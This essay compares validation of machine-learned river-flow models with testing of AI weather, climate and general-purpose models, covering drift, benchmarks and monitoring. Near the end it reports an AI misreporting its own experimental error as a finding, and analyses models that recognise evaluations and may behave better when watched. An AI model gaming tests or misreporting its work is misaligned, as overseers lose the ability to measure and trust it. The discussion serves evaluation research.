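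The operator should also run a model of a different kind, since an LSTM and a conceptual model are less likely to share the same fault. If the two disagree widely, a forecaster has reason to look more closely. Agreement is weaker evidence, because models often share their weather data, as GloFAS, Google's system and AIFL do by using ECMWF forecasts. Before a flood in Belgium in January 2024, AIFL predicted high water up to six days ahead, but its forecast of 27 December missed the peak because the weather forecast contained too little rain. Another river model with the same input would probably have missed it too.

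When models disagree, forecasters need to know why. *Context-Aware Concept Distillation for Trustworthy Flood Prediction* (Levinkopf, Morin and Goldman, 2026) summarises an LSTM's flood predictions using six patterns, such as delayed snowmelt, so that authorities can compare these patterns with what they know about the event. However, the summary only approximates the LSTM, with a median NSE of 0.70 against the LSTM's own predictions, so a plausible explanation may not be the real reason for a prediction.

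### Why errors on rare events appear late

Suppose a model misses half of all 50-year floods. On one river, such a flood has a 2% chance each year, so the average wait for the first miss is 100 years. Across 200 independent rivers, the average wait is only six months, so services have a strong reason to pool their results.

Pooling has limits, however. Li, Razavi and colleagues found that only about 260 of the 5,065 gauged basins they examined had a 100-year flood on record. One storm can flood many neighbouring rivers, so the events are not independent. An average error across continents also may not apply to a particular basin.

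Errors in long droughts are slow to detect for a different reason. An eight-year drought provides thousands of daily errors but is only one example of a long drought. The first two years may look like earlier dry years, and by the time a steady overestimate is clear, the operator may already have released too much water. Falling groundwater and errors on nearby rivers that dried out first can give an earlier warning.

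### How much of the past to retrain on

Retraining on recent years lets a model adapt quickly, but those years may contain no large flood or long drought. A longer record contains more of these rare events, but also more years in which the catchment behaved differently from how it does now.

A simple correction to the spring runoff forecast shows the trade-off. Suppose the forecast's bias grows steadily, and the operator estimates next year's bias as the average error over the last few years. Yearly errors still scatter by 25 mm. The table gives the typical error of that estimate:

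| Years used | Bias grows 2 mm a year | Bias grows 0.5 mm a year | Chance that the years include a 20-year flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 mm | 11 mm | 23% |
| 10 | 14 mm | 8 mm | 40% |
| 30 | 31 mm | 9 mm | 79% |

Five years is slightly better than ten if the change is fast, and ten is best if it is slow. The operator rarely knows which it is. A network has many more values to estimate than this one correction, so it needs more data.

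One compromise is AIFL's two-stage training, first on forty years of reconstructed weather and then on four years of weather forecasts. This gave a median KGE of 0.663, compared with 0.645 for training on the forecasts alone and 0.604 for mixing both kinds of data in a single stage. The longer training also included about 16,500 extra gauges, so the improvement may come from more rivers rather than more years. The experiment tested adaptation to a new weather source, not to changed catchments.

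Compared with the first stage alone, the second stage lowered KGE by more than 0.1 at 22.7% of gauges and raised it by more than 0.1 at 17.7%. The median KGE fell slightly, but the mean rose from 0.21 to 0.44 because some very poor results improved a great deal. An operator should therefore compare the old and new versions on each river and keep the old one where it performs better. Keeping past floods and droughts in every retraining set is also worthwhile. The operator should also run the new version through checks such as HydroTuring before it replaces the old one.

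### Decisions that tolerate a wrong model

Monitoring can't catch every error in time, so the decisions themselves should allow for some. Suppose a water district must tell farmers in April how much water they will get. One model predicts 100 units of inflow and another predicts 60. Each unit that the district promises but can't deliver costs 3, because crops die. Each unit that arrives but that nobody planned for costs 1, because fields stay empty. If the district can offer extra water in June, farmers can still recover half of that second loss:

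| Decision in April | Cost if 100 units arrive | Cost if 60 units arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Promise 100 | 0 | 120 |
| Promise 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Promise 60 and offer any extra in June | 20 | 0 |

Promising 100 is the better choice only if the higher forecast has more than a 75% chance of being right, or more than 86% if June offers are possible. The district can choose the third plan without deciding which model is better, as long as neither deserves that much confidence.

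When a reservoir rule fixes the whole season's releases from one April forecast, any forecast error causes a loss. An adjustable rule releases water in stages, depending on measured storage and updated forecasts, so the operator can correct part of the error. But farmers and cities get less certainty in April, and a reservoir's licence may have to change before its operator can depart from fixed dates.

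Structures such as levees and spillways are hard to adjust once built, so they need a safety margin from the start. The size of that margin should depend on how wrong the model could be in an extreme flood, not on its average error. If an LSTM predicts a peak of 40 mm a day and the river reaches 100 mm, as can happen in the largest floods, a 20% margin raises the design to only 48 mm. A wider margin costs more to build, but for a dam above a town, the flood damage from relying on a single model may cost far more.

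## Applying the lessons to other learned AI systems

Much of the hydrologists' advice applies to other learned models. Anyone with such a model can test it under contrasting conditions, change one input at a time, train it on data from varied places and track its errors in use. One of these ideas came to hydrology from AI research. Li and colleagues write that HydroTuring applies the idea behind CheckList, a method for testing language software, to physical laws. We infer most of the other parallels below from separate studies that were not intended to compare their systems with river models.

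### Weather models trained on an older climate

AI weather models are the closest case to river models because the same warming affects both. Most learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather, to predict the atmosphere a few hours ahead. Feeding each prediction back in as the next input extends the forecast to days, or to decades in some climate models.

Such a model's forecasts can resemble the climate of its training years. *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (2025) covers two weather models, FourCastNet and Pangu-Weather, run for 2020–2025, and a climate model, ACE2, run for 1996–2010. All three produced northern winters that were too cold over land, with average temperatures typical of 15 to 20 years earlier. ACE2's error was largest in the regions and seasons that had warmed most, which suggests the cause was outdated training data rather than a general fault.

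In *Adapting AI Weather Foundation Models to a Changing Climate*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained the Aurora weather model on data from 1959–1968 and then ran it through 1969–2022 in chronological order. Without updates, its errors in air temperature near the ground were larger when temperatures had moved further from those of the early reference period. Warming may not be the only cause, since the observations behind ERA5 also changed a great deal over those decades.

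Xiong and colleagues then let the model correct itself as measurements came in. Part of their method keeps a running average of recent errors at each place:

new correction = (1 − α) × old correction + α × latest error

The value of α sets how quickly older data lose influence on the model. If the model updates daily and α is 0.023, a forecast that is always 1 °C too cold receives half the needed correction after 30 days and three-quarters after 60. With a larger α, the model adapts faster but follows more of the random error. A river forecaster faces the same trade-off when choosing how many years of data to retrain on.

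The full method, which also adjusts part of the network, cut the squared error of six-hour forecasts by 59% for the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, but by less than 1% for the eastward wind about 1.5 km up. So monitoring and correction also work in weather forecasting, where the outcome is known within hours, though the benefit varies widely. They can't help with a projection for 2080, because its errors can't be measured yet.

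### Climate models with warmer seas

Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026), in *AIMIP Phase 1*, compared eight learned climate models from six groups. The models were trained on ERA5, nearly all of them only on 1979–2014, and received sea temperatures as an input. Most were closer to ERA5's average climate than GFDL-CM4, a conventional physical model, although that model had not been tuned to ERA5.

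Henn and colleagues used both kinds of test that hydrologists recommend. They checked how well each model reproduced the warming of 2015–2024, and they also requested runs with every sea surface 2 °C or 4 °C warmer. No measurements exist for such a world, but theory and physical models agree that land should warm more than the sea. For the seven models compared at the finer resolution, the results were:

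| Model | Warming of 2015–2024 | Land when the seas are warmer |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM-HRD | Captured better | Warms more than the sea |
| DLESyM | Captured better | Warms more than the sea |
| ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | Captured better | Warms, but without the extra warming |
| ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle-1.3, MD-1.5 | Captured less well | Cools |

The three models that cooled the land had also captured recent warming less well than the others, so a test on the past decade would have given some sign of this failure. But the test would not have been sufficient, because both ArchesWeather models did well on it and still missed the extra warming over land. This fits Klemeš's view that passing a test on past contrasts is necessary but not sufficient. The pattern is an inference from a handful of models, some closely related, and DLESyM's training data included the first year and a half of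 the test decade.

Built-in physics doesn't fully explain the ranking either. NeuralGCM-HRD, a hybrid that contains equations for atmospheric motion, and DLESyM, a fully learned model, both came fairly close to GFDL-CM4.

Like adding 4 °C to a river model's weather, the warm-sea test can create inputs that no real climate would produce. Sea temperature has no value over land, so developers have to fill the gap. In four of the models they used constant values, which stayed the same when the seas were warmed, so the network received a warmed ocean beside an unwarmed continent. This may have contributed to the failures, but ACE2.1-ERA5 did not use constant values and still simulated cooling over land.

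Henn and colleagues left carbon dioxide out of the inputs because it rises steadily, so a network can use it as a clock and learn when particular El Niños happened. They think this omission probably explains why the newer version of ACE2 failed to capture the warming trend, since an earlier version that received carbon dioxide did capture it. But the earlier version's success was weak evidence that it had learned how carbon dioxide warms the air, because carbon dioxide and temperature have risen together throughout the record. Networks that predict river flow can make a similar mistake when they attribute the effect of sunlight to temperature.

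A developer can also force a model to keep its simulated atmosphere warm. *WIND* (2026) describes how unconstrained models that start from a warmer atmosphere drift back towards their training climate, and prevents this in 24-hour runs by fixing the global averages at every step. This helps users explore what a given storm might do in warmer air. However, the user supplies the warming, so the result can't show whether the model would have predicted it.

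### Heat and storms beyond the record

*Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), like similar papers by climate researchers, connects these problems to extreme weather. It treats forecasting a record-breaking event as a smaller version of projecting a climate that nobody has observed.

Published results conflict on how well AI models forecast record-breaking weather. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, found that AI models underestimated how often records were broken and by how much. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that much of the reported gap between AI and physics-based models comes from comparing two different kinds of forecast.

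Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be any of ten values, from 33 to 42 °C in one-degree steps, and the record is 40 °C. There is a 20% chance of a new record. A network trained to minimise squared error predicts the average, 37.5 °C, which does not reveal that chance. A single run of a physical model could give any of the ten values, including 42 °C. If an evaluator looks only at days when the record was broken, the physical run will tend to look better even if both models contain the same information.

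Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensembles, using forecasts of heat over land in 2022. They counted a record when the temperature exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour. The table also gives the improvement in the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 for a record, 0 for none):

| Ensemble | Records hotter than every run | Improvement in Brier score, three days ahead |
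|---|---|---|
| European physical model (ECMWF) | 39–45% | |
| The same, statistically corrected | 9–16% | 14% |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 9–17% | 24% |

The AI ensembles were clearly better than the raw physical ensemble. They had a smaller advantage over the corrected version, and no advantage in the share of records missed entirely. The AI models also did better when compared with measurements from 5,778 weather stations, but about half of the station records were still hotter than every AI run, while 62–63% were hotter than every run in the physical ensemble.

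As with rivers, the results depend on the reference data. Two standard estimates of the 2022 weather contained about 796,000 and 623,000 records, and only 317,000 were in both. The AI models were clearly better when judged against one estimate, but against the other the ranking depended on the score and the time of day.

These results cover one variable in one year, and a record for one place may be ordinary in a hotter place that the model has trained on. Wessel and colleagues say they can't rule out that the models extrapolate poorly. But their findings show that whether a claim about "AI models" is true can depend on whether the model predicts an average or a range, just as an LSTM's performance on floods depends on which LSTM and which floods a hydrologist tests.

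*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested extrapolation more directly. The researchers trained FourCastNet on data without category 3 to 5 storms, then tested it on category 5 storms. It predicted global weather about as well as when trained on the full data, but could not forecast the strongest storms accurately. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model kept some skill at forecasting them there. This supports the space-for-time argument for storms, provided that strong ones have occurred somewhere.

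Newer models do better on the storms that actually occur. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluates three probabilistic models on 178 tropical cyclones. On a standard score for probability forecasts, the two in operational use improved on the European ensemble by a larger percentage near cyclones than over the whole globe. But these models had strong storms in their training data, so the result doesn't contradict the FourCastNet experiment.

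A good average can also hide poor performance on a rare kind of event. According to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025), Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physical models overall in 2020–2024 but was worse on storms that turned suddenly. Pangu-Weather is an older model that gives a single forecast, so newer ensembles may not have this weakness.

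### Benchmarks split by time and place

Machine learning researchers outside the earth sciences have a counterpart to Klemeš's scheme. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) collects ten datasets in which the test data come from different times, places or groups of people than the training data.

In one task, a model identifies how people use land or buildings from satellite images. It trains on images taken before 2013 and is tested on images from 2016 onwards, and its score is its accuracy in the world region where it does worst. A model with standard training scored 32%. A second model, trained on the same amount of data but with some images from the test period, scored 49%. Both models were tested on the same images, so the difference of about 16 points is not due to harder images.

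Hydrologists could use this control. When a river model scores lower in warm years, the cause may be partly that those years are harder to simulate and partly that they were missing from its training data. Training a second network with some of the warm years included, and testing both networks on the remaining warm years, would separate the two causes.

In another WILDS task, a network that detects tumours in tissue slides was 93% accurate on slides from the hospitals in its training data and 70% accurate on slides from a new hospital. Accuracy at the new hospital also varied by several percentage points between repeated training runs, so a good result from one run would have been weak evidence that the network worked well there.

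Koh and colleagues included only datasets in WILDS where a new time or place lowered model performance, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often this happens. They also tested other datasets, including customer reviews from later years, where accuracy barely fell. A change in conditions is therefore a reason to retest a model, but it doesn't show that the model has failed.

### Changing one input in a language model

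Perturbation tests can also be used on language models, but the tester needs a change with a predictable effect. CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), uses templates to generate such changes. Some edits, such as replacing one city with another in a customer's complaint, should leave the answer the same. Others should move it in a known direction. Adding "I hated the food" to a review should not make the model rate the review as more positive, just as warmer air with the same rain should not normally increase a river's yearly runoff.

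Ribeiro and colleagues tested five programs, three of them commercial, that rate whether a text is positive or negative. Changing the location mentioned in the text altered the rating in 6% to 21% of cases. Adding a negative phrase noticeably raised the score in 35% of cases for one commercial program and almost never for another. These programs are much weaker than today's language models, so we can infer little about current systems from these results, but the same method still works on current systems.

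Li and colleagues explain why such tests are needed even with a long record. If six variables describe a catchment's condition, and each has ten levels, there are a million combinations. Forty years of daily data contain 14,610 days, so they can cover at most 1.5% of those combinations. Requests to a general AI system can vary far more, so a fixed set of test questions covers an even smaller share of them.

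### Equal benchmark scores and unequal work

General AI systems now show a form of equifinality. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by the standard it sets for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, and none of the six models met the standard.

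The index can hide differences even between benchmarks. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee notes that an earlier pair of models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, scored 166 and 164 on the index when they came out. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164. A single score for a river model can likewise hide whether it gets the flood peak or the total volume right.

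*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) discusses why models' benchmark results differ from their performance on real work. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them. Real tasks also require a model to gather context and use judgement. In one case, GPT-6 Astra left so little room for answers in a pilot experiment that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported this as a finding about the models it was testing.

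The Epoch results come from one organisation's tasks, and the gap may exist mainly because the work is harder than the benchmarks, rather than because conditions shifted. The results still support the narrower conclusion that equal scores on one set of tasks don't imply equal performance on another. A buyer choosing between two models should therefore test both on a sample of the intended work, just as a forecaster should test models on the river where they will be used.

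### Training on the test

Evidence is mixed on whether training an AI model for a particular test improves its behaviour elsewhere. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) reports that training older Claude models on cases like those in a test improved their scores on that test but not in separate audits. Training them to advise people on ethical dilemmas generalised much better, and cut misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero.

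Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) reported a more encouraging result in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents search for training methods that reduced ten known kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. The agents tuned each method on several public benchmarks at once. The best methods also reduced failures on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer audit conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger.

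Using several benchmarks may explain part of the difference, since a method that works on all of them is less likely to depend on the details of one. That would resemble the benefit of training a river model on many catchments, but neither study tests this explanation. Chen and colleagues' methods also targeted failures that researchers already knew how to measure. Both studies support keeping at least one test out of development.

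### Tasks without a water balance

A hydrologist who doesn't know the true flow can still reject a model that produces more runoff than rain over many years. Most AI tasks have no check this firm. A legal summary or medical advice has no conserved quantity, and experts may disagree about which of two answers is better.

Some tasks do have strict checks. A computer can verify each step of a formal proof, and a program must pass its tests. But a valid proof may prove the wrong statement, much as a river model can conserve water and still overestimate evaporation. A developer who builds in a rule for such a task still has to ask which errors the rule allows.

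The lack of a firm check also makes monitoring harder. A river gauge measures the outcome every day, but someone may have to read an AI system's work to find out whether it is correct. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 tasks a month and staff check 100 at random. If 1% of the tasks contain a serious error, the sample has a 63% chance of including at least one of them. If 0.1% do, the chance is only 10%, although ten tasks a month still contain a serious error. Staff could check more of the tasks where an error would do serious harm, and delay any step that people can't undo. These measures would help for the same reason that staged water releases do.

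### Systems that change their surroundings

A river forecast can change the flow downstream if it leads a dam operator to release water, but it can't change the rain, and hydrologists can usually measure the release and account for it. Many AI systems affect their surroundings more directly and in ways that are harder to record. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in *Performative Prediction*.

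Suppose a bank uses a neural network to block fraudulent transfers. Criminals learn which transfers get through and change their methods, so the model itself causes the relation between a transfer's features and fraud to shift. The bank also never finds out which blocked transfers were honest, so its new data are incomplete. Retraining on recent data can help when a catchment changes slowly, but here it may prompt the criminals to change their methods again. The bank could let a small random share of low-value transfers through to keep its data representative, though this would allow some fraud.

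### Systems that recognise a test

A catchment behaves the same way whether or not a hydrologist is testing a model of it, and an LSTM cannot recognize that it is being tested. Advanced language models may recognize tests and behave differently during them. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

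A model may suspect that it is being tested without changing its behavior. But if it did behave better when it suspected a test, the measured failure rate could be far too low. Suppose it never misbehaves when it suspects a test and misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. If it suspected a test in 96% of test cases, evaluators would measure a failure rate of 0.4%. If it rarely suspected a test in actual use, the true rate would be close to 10%, or about 25 times as high.

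More test cases of the same kind would make the 0.4% figure more precise but would not correct it. Hydrology offers no remedy, because hydrologists test models on the assumption that only the inputs affect a model's response. Evaluators could make tests more like real use, or check samples of real use directly, but both become harder as models get better at distinguishing tests from real use.

### Much broader training data

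General models are trained on a far wider range of subjects and situations than river models, which learn from a few thousand gauges covering a limited range of climates. A request that is new to the user may therefore still resemble something in a general model's training data. The training sets in WILDS were also comparatively narrow, so the risk for a large modern model may be lower than those results suggest.

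Broad training data also makes the risk harder to measure. A hydrologist can withhold the warm years and be sure the network never trained on them. With a model trained on much of the internet, an evaluator often can't tell whether the test questions, or close copies of them, were in the training data. Questions written after the training data was collected avoid this problem, but they test the model only on conditions in the following months, which is closer to an ordinary split-sample test than to a projection for 2080.
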